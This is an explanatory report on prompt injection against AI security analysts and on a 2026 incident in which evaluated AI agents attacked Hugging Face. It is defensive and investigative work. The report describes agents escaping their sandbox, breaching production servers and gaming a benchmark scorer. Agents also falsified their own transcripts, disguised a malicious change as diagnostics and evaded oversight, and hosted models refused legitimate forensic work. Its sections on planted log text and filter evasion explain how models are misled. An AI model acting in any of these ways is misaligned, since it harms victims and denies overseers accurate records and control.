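When judging how serious an alert was, the models got 27 to 56 per cent of the attacked cases wrong. They also misjudged some clean cases, so the planted text did not cause all of these mistakes. The better measure of the attack's effect is the share of cases that the models judged correctly without the planted text and incorrectly with it, which was 19 to 25 per cent.

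Summaries failed 8 to 23 per cent of the time, much less often than in the GPT-4o mini tests. Better models may explain part of the difference, but the scoring was also fairly lenient, since a summary could pass with only half of the required points.

Karanjai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs*, found much higher rates. Their test set has 12,847 log entries, including 2,569 with text planted to conceal activity, create false alarms, extract information or take over the model's output. The planted text succeeded 83.4 per cent of the time on average against three models in commercial use. Success rates evidently depend so much on the model, the task and the wording that no single figure describes the risk to a particular SOC.

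In *The Weight of Evidence*, Wilson altered one piece of evidence in each trial of a triage agent. Changing a single attacker-controlled field was enough to change a verdict, and the agent's reasoning stayed coherent, so a successful attack can look like competent work. Wilson recommends monitoring silent closures first. People rarely look again at an alert the agent has closed, while a false alarm reaches an analyst who can discover the mistake.

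### What each defence leaves over

#### Marking data as untrusted

Marking where each field begins and ends takes little effort and clearly helps in some tasks. It reduced the success rate of false authority claims against GPT-4o mini's classifications from 68 to 15 per cent. It helped much less with summaries, where forged structure still succeeded 75 per cent of the time. Even with the boundaries marked, the model still has to process each field and determine how much weight its contents deserve.

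#### Filtering

A filter is meant to find and remove planted text before the model sees it. Shah tested four commercial and open-source filters on the LogJack texts. Microsoft's filter and ProtectAI's open-source filter each found 1 of the 32 texts, and Google's found none. Amazon's did not inspect the results of tool calls, so it never examined the logs. All the filters detected the same texts once Shah removed the surrounding log format. The timestamps and error messages seem to make planted text look like ordinary operational content.

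Filters that examine one entry at a time can also miss instructions split over several entries. When Karanjai and colleagues split instructions this way, the attack still succeeded 76.4 per cent of the time.

A more aggressive filter can destroy evidence. When Dai and Guerra-Manzanares removed suspicious text and did nothing else, all four models judged severity worse than with no defence. Claude Opus 4.5's failure rate rose from 53 to 73 per cent. When asked to list indicators of compromise, three of the four models found at least 97 per cent without a defence, but with a broad filter the models found only 51 to 75 per cent. A filter may remove an intruder's web address as suspicious text even though the analyst is looking for it. At the online shop, a filter that deleted the whole web request because of its browser name would also delete the only record of the upload.

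A filter can do better if it uses the fixed structure of the records. *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"* proposes such a filter for computer operations, and *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that the filter blocked the attacks without hurting normal performance. That result may not carry over to security work, because an analyst investigating a break-in often needs the text that visitors wrote, which an agent diagnosing a fault can often do without.

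#### Fixed output forms

A fixed form limits what a model can write, but the model can still enter the wrong conclusion in it. In Pandey and Bhujang's experiments, false claims of authority succeeded in 33 per cent of classifications with a fixed form and 15 per cent with marking alone. The researchers suggest that the restricted choice of answers led to more "benign" classifications, though they did not test this explanation.

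A fixed output form worked much better in Nakajima's *The Dark Side of Autonomy* (2026). The agent examined a Windows computer on which the intruder had hidden text in the settings of a scheduled task, instructing the agent to report that it had found no threat. Nakajima tested four models with four styles of request, with 50 runs each. When the request was a casual one for a quick impression, three of the models obeyed the planted text in 74 to 98 per cent of runs, while Gemini 2.5 Flash never did. When the request gave step-by-step instructions and a strict output form, gpt-oss-120B obeyed the planted text in 12 per cent of runs and the other three never did.

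The form may not account for all of the improvement, because the strict request also specified which signs of an attack to look for. The planted text also dictated a sentence that didn't fit anywhere in the form, and an attacker who knew the form could write text that did. Teams should still use precise requests and fixed fields, since they take little effort and most models did much worse with a casual question.

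#### Separating reading from acting

Planted text can't make an agent run a command if the agent lacks the tool or the permission to run commands. Telling the agent not to act is a weaker defence. Shah's instruction to report without fixing anything brought the rate at which seven of the eight models ran the planted command below 2 per cent, but Llama still ran it in 30 per cent of runs.

An agent's report can be false even when its actions are restricted. Nakajima found that limiting an agent's permissions to those of an investigator prevented attacks that took over machines, but not attacks that hid evidence or cast suspicion on harmless programs. LevelBlue's models only wrote summaries, and they still gave the wrong source addresses. *LogJack* counts commands rather than errors in reports, so its low figures for agents told not to act don't show that those agents' findings were reliable.

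Planted instructions can also get through when one model reads the data and another acts on it. In Tenet's attack on the error-tracking service Sentry, the service's own agent read a planted error report and passed on the false repair as its own finding. A coding agent acted on that finding and ran the attacker's program. A reading agent that can pass on free text can also pass on planted instructions. It is safer to let it pass on only specific values, such as an address or an alert number, and to have a person approve any command that changes a system. Shah and Tenet both recommend such approval.

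#### Different rules for different tasks

Dai and Guerra-Manzanares propose a defence that treats each task differently. For lists of indicators, a program collects possible addresses and file names before any suspicious text is removed. For severity, fixed rules outside the model can override its answer. For example, if the evidence shows abuse of a privileged account, the rating becomes "critical" whatever the model wrote.

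This reduced failures in severity ratings to between 5 and 13 per cent, and the models found 94 to 98 per cent of the indicators. In a test that linked several tasks into one investigation, success rose from 58 to 89 per cent. With GPT-5.4 on less controlled data from public sources, failures averaged 8.6 per cent, compared with 13 to 16 per cent for three existing filters.

Most of the improvement in severity ratings came from the fixed rules, which cut failures to between 8 and 17 per cent even without the filter. But the researchers wrote those rules by hand for the kinds of attack in their tests, so the rules would not protect against a new kind. Unlike Tenet, they did not let the attacker adapt the planted text to the model's answers. They also report that the planted text spoiled 6.25 per cent of Qwen's defended severity ratings but that only 4.69 per cent were wrong in total, which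 needs correction or explanation.

When Karanjai and colleagues combined filters, stricter prompts and output checks, 8.4 per cent of attacks still succeeded.

### Repeated attempts

An attacker can try more than once, so the success rate of a single attempt isn't the whole risk. Suppose that each attempt works 12 per cent of the time, about the average for GPT-4o mini with a fixed output form, and that the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of ten works is:

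1 − 0.88^10 ≈ 0.72

Even if a defence stops most attempts, an attacker who wants an agent to run just one harmful command still has a good chance of succeeding.

Hiding an intrusion is harder, because every attempt has to work. Suppose that ten separate events would each give the intruder away, and that planted text hides each one 68 per cent of the time, the rate for false authority claims against the undefended classifier. The chance of hiding all ten is:

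0.68^10 ≈ 0.02

A single correctly reported event may be enough to start an investigation. With a fixed output format and an attack success rate of 33 per cent, the chance of hiding all ten events falls to about 1 in 65,000.

Real attempts are often not independent, however. If a model runs without randomness, the same text with the same evidence should produce nearly the same answer, so ten identical attempts are hardly more likely to succeed than one. Repetition can even reduce the attacker's chances, as in the tests by Emerging Evaluations Project, where success with ten log entries fell from 60.4 per cent with one planted entry to 13.6 per cent with several. The group suggests that the models may have treated the repeated text as noise. An attacker who learns from each refusal can succeed more often than the calculation suggests, but someone outside a company usually can't see how its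 model responded and would have to practise on a copy.

Dependence between attempts helps an intruder who wants to hide an intrusion. In the extreme case, a false claim of authority works on the model either every time or never, and the chance of hiding all ten events is 68 per cent, compared with 2 per cent if the attempts were independent. If the model summarises the events together, one planted text might spoil the whole summary.

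Failed attempts can reveal an attack. GPT-4o detected the planted text in 9.4 per cent of its LogJack runs, so ten independent attempts would all go undetected about 37 per cent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 detected it in 71.9 per cent of runs, so ten attempts would almost never all go undetected. There is rarely an innocent reason for a browser name to contain instructions for a language model, so a team can treat such text as itself a sign of an attack.

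### Cases outside the laboratory

Attackers have begun to use text aimed at AI analysts, although most known examples are in malware, not logs. SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) describes a malicious Mac program that SentinelLABS noticed in early June 2026 through an update to Apple's malware protection. The program can steal browser data and stored passwords and give its operator remote control. SentinelLABS links it with high confidence to a group of malicious programs aligned with North Korea.

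The program also contains 38 false system messages aimed at any language model that analyses it. They report expired credentials, a full disk, a lack of memory and repeated failures. Their layout imitates how analysis software separates its own instructions from the file it is examining, much like the forged structure in Pandey and Bhujang's tests. SentinelLABS thinks the messages are meant to make a model abandon the analysis, cut it short or refuse it.

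A failed analysis is easier to notice than a false verdict of "harmless" if the software passes the file to a person. If the software treats a missing verdict as a clean result, the attack works. SentinelLABS examined the program's code without running it. It reports no test of the messages on a model and no victim whose analysis failed because of them.

Gaslight had predecessors. In 2025, the security company Check Point described a Windows program containing a single instruction aimed at AI-based malware detectors, apparently a proof of concept. Socket later found a false header aimed at AI analysts in Hades, malware that spread through software packages. Leaked Shai-Hulud malware code contained a string intended to stop Claude Code from examining it.

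OpenClaw is an open-source AI assistant that can read its owner's messages, use cloud accounts and run commands. Eye Security's *Log Poisoning in OpenClaw* (2026) found that the program copied two fields from failed connection requests into its log without checking them, which left room for almost 14,800 characters. OpenClaw read the same log when its owner asked for help with a fault. Anyone who could reach the program over the network therefore didn't need to log in to plant text for the model to read. More than 10,000 installations appeared to be reachable from the internet.

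Eye Security tried this on its own installation but couldn't reliably get the agent to follow the planted text. In the example it published, the agent noticed the text and warned the user. OpenClaw's developers fixed the flaw in version 2026.2.13, and GitHub's *OpenClaw log poisoning (indirect prompt injection) via WebSocket headers* (2026) lists earlier versions as affected.

Tenable (2025) showed that text planted in a browser name could steer Gemini Cloud Assist, Google's assistant for cloud customers, when a user asked it about logs. The user would see the planted text only after opening additional details. SecurityWeek reports that Google has since patched the weakness.

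None of these reports describes planted text misleading a real investigation. Tenable's and Tenet's attacks worked against real products, but only in their own demonstrations. Gaslight is evidence that attackers are trying this, but not that it has worked. The lack of known victims is only weak reassurance, because the most visible sign of a successful attack could be a closed alert, and the team would have to reread the original log to find the text that led to its closure.

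## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026: a reconstruction made with AI

Between 9 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. The evaluation used ExploitGym, a test in which agents have to exploit weaknesses in software, and OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. The agents escaped their isolated test environment, reached the internet and got into Hugging Face's production servers. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's timeline at length. According to that timeline, the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that appear to be connected to ExploitGym and a similar test, CyberGym.

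Hugging Face used language models to notice the attack and to reconstruct it. It published a short report, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), on 16 July and a much more detailed one, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. OpenAI and a group of outside researchers later published accounts based on OpenAI's records, so parts of the reconstruction can be compared with evidence that Hugging Face didn't have.

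### An alert with too low a priority

Hugging Face uses a language model to triage its security data, and it credits a combination of signals with revealing the break-in. But the response was slow. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the agents entered the production systems on Saturday 11 July, and the company cut off their access on Monday 13 July.

Two summaries of the company's timeline explain the delay differently. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports that several security tools produced signals, but that these were never combined during the attack. Hatagale, in *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)*, writes that the software did combine them into a coherent warning, but didn't raise the warning's priority or page the on-call staff. The company's first report fits Hatagale's version better.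 Both agree that the alert's priority was too low.

A faster response could have made a large difference. By Hatagale's account, the agents took about thirteen hours to get from one compromised program to administrator rights on several groups of servers. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal pages someone within minutes, including at weekends.

Most triage tests would have counted this as a success, because the software flagged a real attack. Recall doesn't measure whether a person sees the alert in time. Canale's rule of sending the most serious alerts straight to an analyst wouldn't have helped, since it depends on the alert having the right priority.

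The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, published a post-mortem on the incident, which co-author Rob T. Lee summarised for SANS, a security training organisation. He writes that the agents' early exploration looked like a series of weak signals, each below the threshold for escalation. Lowering that threshold would also escalate many more false alarms. Lee instead recommends planting fake credentials and systems. Honest users have no reason to touch them, so a single use is strong evidence of an intruder.

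### Reconstructing 17,613 actions

The agents ran the attack from a third party's computing environment that they had taken over. While stopping the intrusion, Hugging Face recovered some of the agents' own logs from this environment and matched them with its platform's logs. Most victims have only their own records and never see the commands an intruder typed elsewhere.

The recovered logs contained 17,613 actions, which the company grouped into about 6,280 clusters. Most of the actions led nowhere. Hatagale counts only 56 that took data out, or 0.3 per cent. If an analyst had read 100 actions picked at random, the chance of seeing even one of those 56 would have been:

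1 − (1 − 56/17,613)^100 ≈ 0.27

The company therefore ran analysis agents over the whole log to rebuild the timeline, extract indicators of compromise, list the credentials the attackers had touched, and separate real effects from decoy activity.

Adrien Carreira, who co-wrote the report, told Fortune (2026) that every destructive command the attackers sent to the cloud service included a setting that made it a simulation. If a model had missed this setting in the log, its reconstruction would have included damage that never happened.

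The best evidence that the language model helped comes from decoding. The attackers had split up, compressed and encrypted much of their data, and noze reports that a plain search of the logs found only 25 per cent of the exposed secrets. After the model worked out the encoding and found the key, which the attackers had left scattered through their own logs, the team recovered about four times as many secrets. Most were access tokens, which work like passwords. Each secret could have let the attackers back in until the company revoked it.

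This result is also fairly easy to check. The wrong key produces gibberish, and the company can look up whether it ever issued a token, so an invented one would soon be caught. But the 25 per cent is a share of the secrets that the team eventually found, and nobody knows how many it missed. According to the timeline, the team decoded most but not all of the encrypted material.

The model's judgment about which actions were decoys is harder to check. An analyst can test individual cases against the platform's logs, but may never review a real action that the model mislabeled as a decoy.

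#### Hours instead of days

Hugging Face estimates that the analysis took hours instead of the usual days. This is plausible given the size of the log. At one minute per action, one person would need about 294 hours, or nearly 37 eight-hour days, and a team of ten would need almost four days.

The estimate is the company's own, and no second team did the same work without a language model. A realistic comparison would be with people using ordinary software, which can already sort, filter and group log entries, rather than with people reading every line. The estimate also doesn't show how much time people spent checking the model's work. When the first report came out, the company was still assessing whether the attackers had reached customer or partner data, and the full timeline took another eleven days.

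The company also writes that AI let it match the attackers' speed. That can apply only to the analysis, since the attackers had access for about two and a half days.

Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, an online replay of the attack, shows representative commands with sensitive details removed. Hatagale suggests that security teams replay the attack against their own detectors and note which action first sets off an alarm. This could be a useful test of detection, but it would be a weaker test of incident reconstruction. A language model helped produce the reference account, so a second model that made the same mistakes would get a perfect score.

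### When hosted models refuse the evidence

The team had first tried leading commercial models, which run on their providers' computers, but the providers' guardrails blocked the requests. The first report didn't name the models, but the later timeline identified them as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. According to Hatagale, these models refused a large part of the work.

These guardrail refusals are hard to avoid in incident reconstruction because an attacker trying to understand or improve malicious code would send almost the same request as an analyst trying to learn what it did.

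Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it. The team used its own machines to run a version that Nvidia had compressed to need less memory.

#### What the team gained and what it cost

No outside provider could now block the analysis, and the log stayed inside the company. Keeping the log in-house would matter even if hosted models never refused anything, because a log full of stolen credentials is valuable to other attackers, and sending it to a provider creates another copy to protect.

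On the other hand, the team had to set up a new model in the middle of an incident. A large model also needs expensive hardware, which Hugging Face had but many smaller organisations lack. Compressing a model can reduce its accuracy, and the team couldn't fully compare the new model's answers with Claude's because Claude had refused so much of the work.

In Wang and colleagues' tests on compromised servers, GLM-5.1, the predecessor of the model that Hugging Face used, scored only slightly lower on detection than Claude Opus 4.7, which refused one case. An analyst may be better served by a slightly weaker model that answers every time than by a stronger one that sometimes refuses.

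#### The case for guardrails

Providers usually can't tell who is asking, so if they answered every request to explain or decode an attack, they would also help criminals. The most capable models could help criminals the most. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* attributes Claude Fable 5's strict safeguards to the abilities of its underlying model, Claude Mythos.

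The intrusion also supports the case for guardrails, because the agents were running without OpenAI's normal ones. OpenAI says the safeguards on its public products would have recognised the activity as unsafe. That is the company's judgment of its own products, but the attack does show what such models can do without restrictions. Hugging Face says its experience is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

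According to SiliconANGLE (2026), David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, said he saw no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without difficulty. This argument is strong where an open-weight model does the job about as well, because attackers can use that model too, and limiting American models then mainly hinders defenders. Decoding the Hugging Face logs seems to have been such a task. The argument is much weaker for tasks that only the best hosted models can do. An internal OpenAI prototype that the company never intended to release did most of the attacking.

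Guardrails can also be so broad that they catch harmless questions. Understanding AI found that Fable 5 at first switched the user to a less capable model when asked "What is protein?" Anthropic's filter later let the question through.

#### Access for verified responders

Providers could keep strict guardrails for the public and relax them for verified security teams. After the intrusion, OpenAI promised to support Hugging Face's defences as one of its follow-up measures, according to a Chinese news report by 杨 (2026), *GPT内测失控，入侵Hugging Face！GLM-5.2追查万条记录救场*. That promise covered only one victim, and it remains unclear how far providers have since opened access to other verified responders.

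Lee argues that even a formal procedure for exceptions does not replace a model that the team has already tested. For example, if an intrusion starts on a Saturday, a team might wait until Monday for approval. In *Be Ready Before the Attack*, a guide on Hugging Face's blog, Boudier (2026) also advises companies to set up an open-weight model in advance. Hugging Face benefits from this advice because its business depends on people using open models, but the advice is sound for any team that can afford the hardware.

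SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* warns teams not to assume that their tools will work on real traces of an attack. A team can check beforehand by giving its model the complete log of an old incident, including the malicious code, because a cleaned-up log could lack the content that causes the model to refuse.

### Comparing the reconstruction with later accounts

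OpenAI published a technical report on the incident based on its own records. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents exchanged and about 1,300 transcripts, which include the agents' written reasoning. The investigators relied heavily on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read this material.

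| | Hugging Face | OpenAI | METR and Redwood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | Its own logs and logs from the attackers' outside base | Records of its evaluation systems | Messages and transcripts from OpenAI |
| Time of the attack | 9–13 July, inside from 11 July | Internet access from 8 July, break-in 11–13 July | Attack began on 11 July |
| Attacker | An autonomous agent using several OpenAI models | Agents running two models | About 700 agents |
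| Motive | Stealing test solutions | Finding material to solve the test | Mainly learning how the scorer worked |

#### Duration

Hugging Face's first report described an attack over a weekend. The company later put the total at about four and a half days, including about two and a half inside its own systems. OpenAI's starting date of 8 July may be consistent with this timeline, because the earliest action Hugging Face recovered took place at 02:28 UTC on 9 July, when it was still the evening of 8 July in California.

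The logs from the outside base couldn't show what had happened inside OpenAI before the agents reached that base, and a victim has no way to reconstruct those events. OpenAI's records show that agents were already leaving each other messages in an internal software store in May, and that agents took control of the store in late June.

The accounts agree well for the days that both sides could observe. Hugging Face's reconstruction puts 7,677 actions, or 44 per cent of the total, on 11 July, and METR found that the agents' messages also peaked that day. Because the two counts come from different records, their agreement is good evidence that the reconstruction got the overall course of the attack right, though it doesn't confirm the individual steps.

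#### One agent or hundreds

The largest correction was to the number of attackers. METR found that about 1,200 agents used a shared message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Hugging Face had noticed many short-lived computing environments, but even its detailed timeline described a single agent.

skybrian, in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, quotes a passage that may explain the mistake. Each environment started from scratch, yet the agent rebuilt its tools, recovered its communication channels and continued. This looks like one persistent attacker. METR's findings suggest another explanation, which is that new agents picked up the tools and stolen credentials that earlier ones had shared. If hundreds of agents use the same credentials from the same outside base, the victim's logs may contain nothing that separates them.

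The mistake probably did little harm to the clean-up, because revoking a credential locks out every agent that uses it. It would have mattered more to a team trying to stop the attack at its source, because shutting down one agent would have left hundreds of others running.

#### Motive

Hugging Face concluded that the agents were trying to steal the test solutions, and said this was an inference. The inference was reasonable because the datasets the agents opened appeared to contain ExploitGym and CyberGym material.

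METR's researchers, who could read the agents' reasoning, think instead that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the ExploitGym scorer worked. Each ExploitGym task requires the agent to obtain a "flag", a piece of data that proves it has broken into the target. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had found a way to calculate the flags without doing the tasks, so they already had the answers. But they wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag they hadn't obtained in the intended way.

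An agent looking for solutions and an agent looking for scoring software would leave much the same traces in Hugging Face's logs, because both would search for ExploitGym files. Even a better model could not have determined the motive from those logs alone, although a careful one could have listed both explanations. OpenAI's account is closer to Hugging Face's, as it describes agents looking for models, datasets and solutions that might help with their tasks.

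#### Extent of the damage

Hugging Face has better evidence than OpenAI about what happened on Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI reports that the agents gained the equivalent of administrator access to one group of connected servers and a privileged foothold in another. Both noze and Hatagale, summarising Hugging Face's timeline, report administrator access to several groups. Transcripts show what an agent tried and what responses it got, but the server owner's logs and settings show which permissions the agent had. Hugging Face's version is therefore more credible on this point, though the public accounts don't explain the discrepancy.

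Even the victim's logs have limits. According to noze, Hugging Face used network traffic records to rule out a bulk theft from one internal database. Such records measure how much data left, so they could miss the theft of a few passwords, which take up almost no space.

breached.company describes the accounts by OpenAI, Hugging Face, METR and the software company JFrog as independent and as supporting each other on the forensics. They are less independent than that suggests. Hugging Face's timeline refers to OpenAI for the escape from the test environment, OpenAI's report drew partly on METR's work, and METR didn't set out to check OpenAI's claims. Where one account borrows from another, their agreement adds little.

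### Misleading traces and the decision to rebuild

The CSA post-mortem, published before the August reports, gives the clearest sign of how far Hugging Face's team trusted its reconstruction. Lee writes that the attackers left benchmark code across the company's systems, and that responders couldn't tell it from real rootkits, which are programs that hide an intruder's control of a machine. The logs also contained long passages in which the agents talked to themselves. The team rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies.

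Lee calls such traces hallucinated artefacts and thinks that the agents produced them without meaning to deceive anyone. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, an intruder forged the file date on purpose, but the effect on an investigator can be similar. An agent's note that it has taken over a server may be a plan, a mistake or a fact. If a model summarises a mistaken note as fact, the attacker's error becomes a fabricated finding. As with the forged date, a citation check wouldn't catch this, so the investigator has to look for signs of the takeover on the server itself.

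Lee's account also qualifies the company's statement that AI helped it separate real effects from decoys. The analysis may have done this well for many of the recorded actions, but the team still wasn't confident enough to keep the suspicious machines.

Rebuilding was probably the right choice even if most of those machines were clean. Suppose that rebuilding a server takes 4 hours of work and that a missed rootkit would eventually cost 2,000. Rebuilding is then cheaper whenever the chance of a rootkit exceeds:

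4 / 2,000 = 0.2 per cent

The team would need an analysis that made them more than 99.8 per cent certain the server was clean to justify leaving it alone. No controlled test of language models has shown accuracy close to that. The required certainty is lower if rebuilding would shut down a hospital's systems for a day, or if the team has no clean copies.

Lee concludes that rebuilding from clean copies is better than reconstructing an attack path that may be partly imaginary. The team still needed some reconstruction to decide which third of its infrastructure to rebuild. A clean server also does not keep out an intruder who has a valid password. Hugging Face revoked the credentials it knew were affected and then began replacing others as a precaution, which protected against thefts that the reconstruction had missed.

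## The METR and Redwood inquiry: AI agents as investigators

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research conducted the most detailed study of the Hugging Face intrusion. They spent six days working in OpenAI's offices between 29 July and 16 August 2026, and AI agents did most of the reading. METR published the results on 26 August, including an unusually frank account of the agents' mistakes.

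### Too much for three people to read

The more than 70,000 messages and files from the attackers' message board were spread over about 1.2 million entries, mostly fragments of files.

Many of the roughly 1,300 transcripts ran to millions of tokens. If the average was 2 million tokens, or about 1.5 million words, one transcript would take a person 100 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Three people working twelve hours a day for six days could have read about two transcripts.

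The researchers therefore had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, read the transcripts, running as analysis agents that often directed further agents. OpenAI provided free computing that METR values at roughly $400,000, or about $300 per transcript. OpenAI also raised the team's limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. At the higher rate, and with the same assumed length, the model could read all the transcripts in under seven minutes.

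Guardrails initially hindered the team's work, as they had Hugging Face's. OpenAI then gave the team access to the model without its filters for cybersecurity requests. Few other investigators could expect such access.

Much of the work consisted of twelve sweeps, in which the researchers looked for one kind of behaviour at a time, such as attacking Hugging Face or trying to warn a human. In each sweep, the model read every transcript in pieces, listed the entries that showed the behaviour and rated each from 1 to 5 for importance. Another agent then read the top-rated entries and a random selection of the others, and wrote up its conclusions. The finding that about 700 agents joined the attack comes from one of these sweeps.

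### What the analysis agents got wrong

One analysis agent left out a large part of the data when making an early figure, and the researchers took some time to notice. Another fabricated differences between two sets of transcripts. A third searched the transcripts for anything interesting and found real conflicts between the attacking agents, but many of its claims did not hold up when checked.

False alarms did little harm when there were few enough for a person to check. The sweep for agents that considered alerting a human returned ten cases, of which METR counts three to six as genuine, a precision of 30 to 60 per cent. Nobody could read everything the sweep had passed over, so its recall is unknown. The finding that almost no agent considered alerting anyone depends on that recall.

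GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was studying. One attacking agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code and labelled it as harmless diagnostics. The analysis agent's write-up didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the researchers had a second agent, running the same kind of model, review the case, it made the account worse by suggesting that the first analysis might have made the behaviour sound too serious, because other agents on the board had approved it. That approval worked much like the false claims of authority in Pandey and Bhujang's experiments, although nobody had planted it to fool an investigator.

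The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was often hard to understand and often didn't highlight the main findings. Reading a thousand pages at three minutes a page takes 50 hours, not counting the time needed to check the claims. The researchers didn't have time to read and use much of the final analysis for three of the twelve sweeps (joint projects, team structures and the evasion of security checks).

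The researchers also couldn't take the evidence with them when they left OpenAI's offices. METR says in several footnotes that they added an anecdote later and couldn't go back to confirm a detail, such as whether an agent had carried out its plan.

These limits also affect the inquiry's finding that the attackers mainly wanted to learn about the scorer. Part of the evidence comes from analysis agents that labelled the motives of 100 attackers that joined during the busiest hour. The agents labelled 97 attackers as interested in the scorer and 89 as looking for solutions or records of earlier attempts, so at least 86 received both labels. When asked for each attacker's main motive, the analysis agents chose the scorer for about 60 per cent and solutions or earlier attempts for about 30 per cent.

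The researchers didn't have time to inspect these labels in detail, and they think the two motives were often hard to tell apart. The finding is still plausible because the attackers already had the answers, but the 60 to 30 split is much less certain.

The errors fit an earlier finding in METR's *June 2026 progress report* that AI agents do well where progress is easy to verify and much worse where a task needs strategic judgment. In the inquiry, analysis agents helped rebuild 4,489 files from fragments on the message board. A program can test whether a rebuilt file opens, but no such test exists for whether an agent meant to deceive someone.

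### How the researchers checked the work

#### Finding out what was missing

OpenAI had first supplied about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To see how much of the attack these covered, the researchers drew 100 messages at random from the board and had an analysis agent look for the transcript in which each was written. Fifteen of the messages concerned Hugging Face, and the agent found the transcripts for only three. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six. It then repeated the test with about 300 messages about the attack and concluded that the transcripts held roughly 30 per cent of the relevant activity.

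However carefully they read the 285 transcripts, the researchers could not have made that estimate without a separately kept record to compare them with. A company can do the same after a break-in by picking connections at random from its firewall log and checking whether its reconstruction accounts for each one.

OpenAI then supplied almost 1,200 transcripts, some of which the team already had, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the board. In a new sample of 100 messages, the analysis agent traced 93 to the exact action that wrote them and another six to an agent in the set. METR concludes that these agents wrote well over 95 per cent of the messages. If the true share were only 95 per cent, the chance of failing to trace at most one message in 100 would be:

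0.95^100 + 100 × 0.05 × 0.95^99 ≈ 0.04

The conclusion is therefore reasonable, although an analysis agent did the tracing, and any false matches would make the result look better than it is. Many transcripts also have gaps, so the researchers think they captured a little over 90 per cent of the activity on the board.

#### Reconstructing the times

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. The analysis agents looked for moments when an attacker happened to see the real time, then spaced the other actions evenly between them. If an attacker saw 14:00 and, ten steps later, 14:10, the agents would assign 14:06 to the sixth step.

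To test this method, the researchers hid known times one by one and estimated them from their neighbours. Over about 139,000 trials, the median error was 12 seconds, 99.8 per cent of the estimates were within five minutes, and the worst error was about nine hours. Known times tend to occur close together, so the test mostly covered stretches where times were easy to estimate.

The researchers then asked OpenAI for the exact times of 20 actions. They had taken ten of the times from the transcript, and these were accurate to within a few seconds. They had only estimates for the other ten, which were accurate to within a few minutes. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because even if one estimate in five were badly wrong, a sample of ten would contain no bad ones about 11 per cent of the time.

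Errors of a few minutes can change which of two agents appears to have discovered something first, though they hardly affect the finding of which day most agents turned to Hugging Face. In one case, the analysis dated an act of tampering to before the message board existed. METR thinks this was a mistake, perhaps in the time, the order of the transcript or the label.

### Falsified records

Because of their mistaken belief about the scorer, some of the attacking agents tried to falsify their own transcripts, and they succeeded on a small scale. At least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent, contain tool records that don't match what the agent did. The researchers found only small, obvious trials. They looked for subtler or more extensive falsification and found none, but they acknowledge that a good enough forgery might be undetectable.

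Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, writes that the team made this discovery on its second-to-last day. A sweep for deception on an earlier visit had missed it. If the inquiry had ended after the two days first planned, or even after four, the published report would probably have treated these records as genuine. Cotra adds that the attackers were trying to fool a program, but their methods would affect the same transcripts a human might review.

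The sweep that counted the falsified records missed several cases the researchers already knew about, including one by the agent that founded the message board. METR therefore expects the true figure to be somewhat higher than 7 per cent. It doesn't report how many known cases it compared with the sweep's results, so readers can't calculate the sweep's recall. If recall was 80 per cent, about 120 transcripts, or 9 per cent, would contain false records.

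Agents could post to the message board under any name, and one impersonated another by accident. Tracing messages to the transcripts in which agents wrote them largely solved this problem. It is harder to know whether anyone altered the board afterwards. The agents had gained administrator rights over the servers that hosted it by 19 July, and OpenAI copied it on 20 July. The researchers saw agents try to delete or change messages but never saw one succeed. They think major changes are unlikely, but they had no transcripts from those last days to check.

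Both kinds of record were open to tampering, but a forger would have had to change them consistently to survive a comparison between them.

### A model investigating its own kind

GPT-5.6 Sol also ran about 5 per cent of the attacking agents. Nearly all the others ran on an unreleased research model, which OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes as comparable in scale. In a small share of the transcripts, the analysis agents were therefore reading the work of the same model that ran them.

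The most likely harm is that the investigating model shares a blind spot with the model it investigates. A model that would also have taken the board's approval as permission is less likely to notice that it wasn't. The "harmless diagnostics" case looks like this kind of mistake, though the researchers found no evidence that either analysis agent played down the deception on purpose.

The more disturbing possibility is that the model deliberately deceived the researchers. AI agents sometimes lie, and this model had knowingly helped other agents with unwanted activity. METR also worries that reading about agents working together could have made the model more likely to side with them. The researchers noticed no lying in its analysis, but they aren't confident they would have caught it.

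A dishonest analysis agent would have had trouble falsifying some of the work, because OpenAI's 20 exact times came from outside the model and a person could look up the action an agent had traced a message to. A biased or dishonest agent could have done the most damage in the sweeps, where it could have rated an incriminating entry 1 instead of 5 and probably nobody would have read the entry. The finding that attackers rarely reasoned about hiding from people relies heavily on these sweeps, although it matches the impression of OpenAI's own staff.

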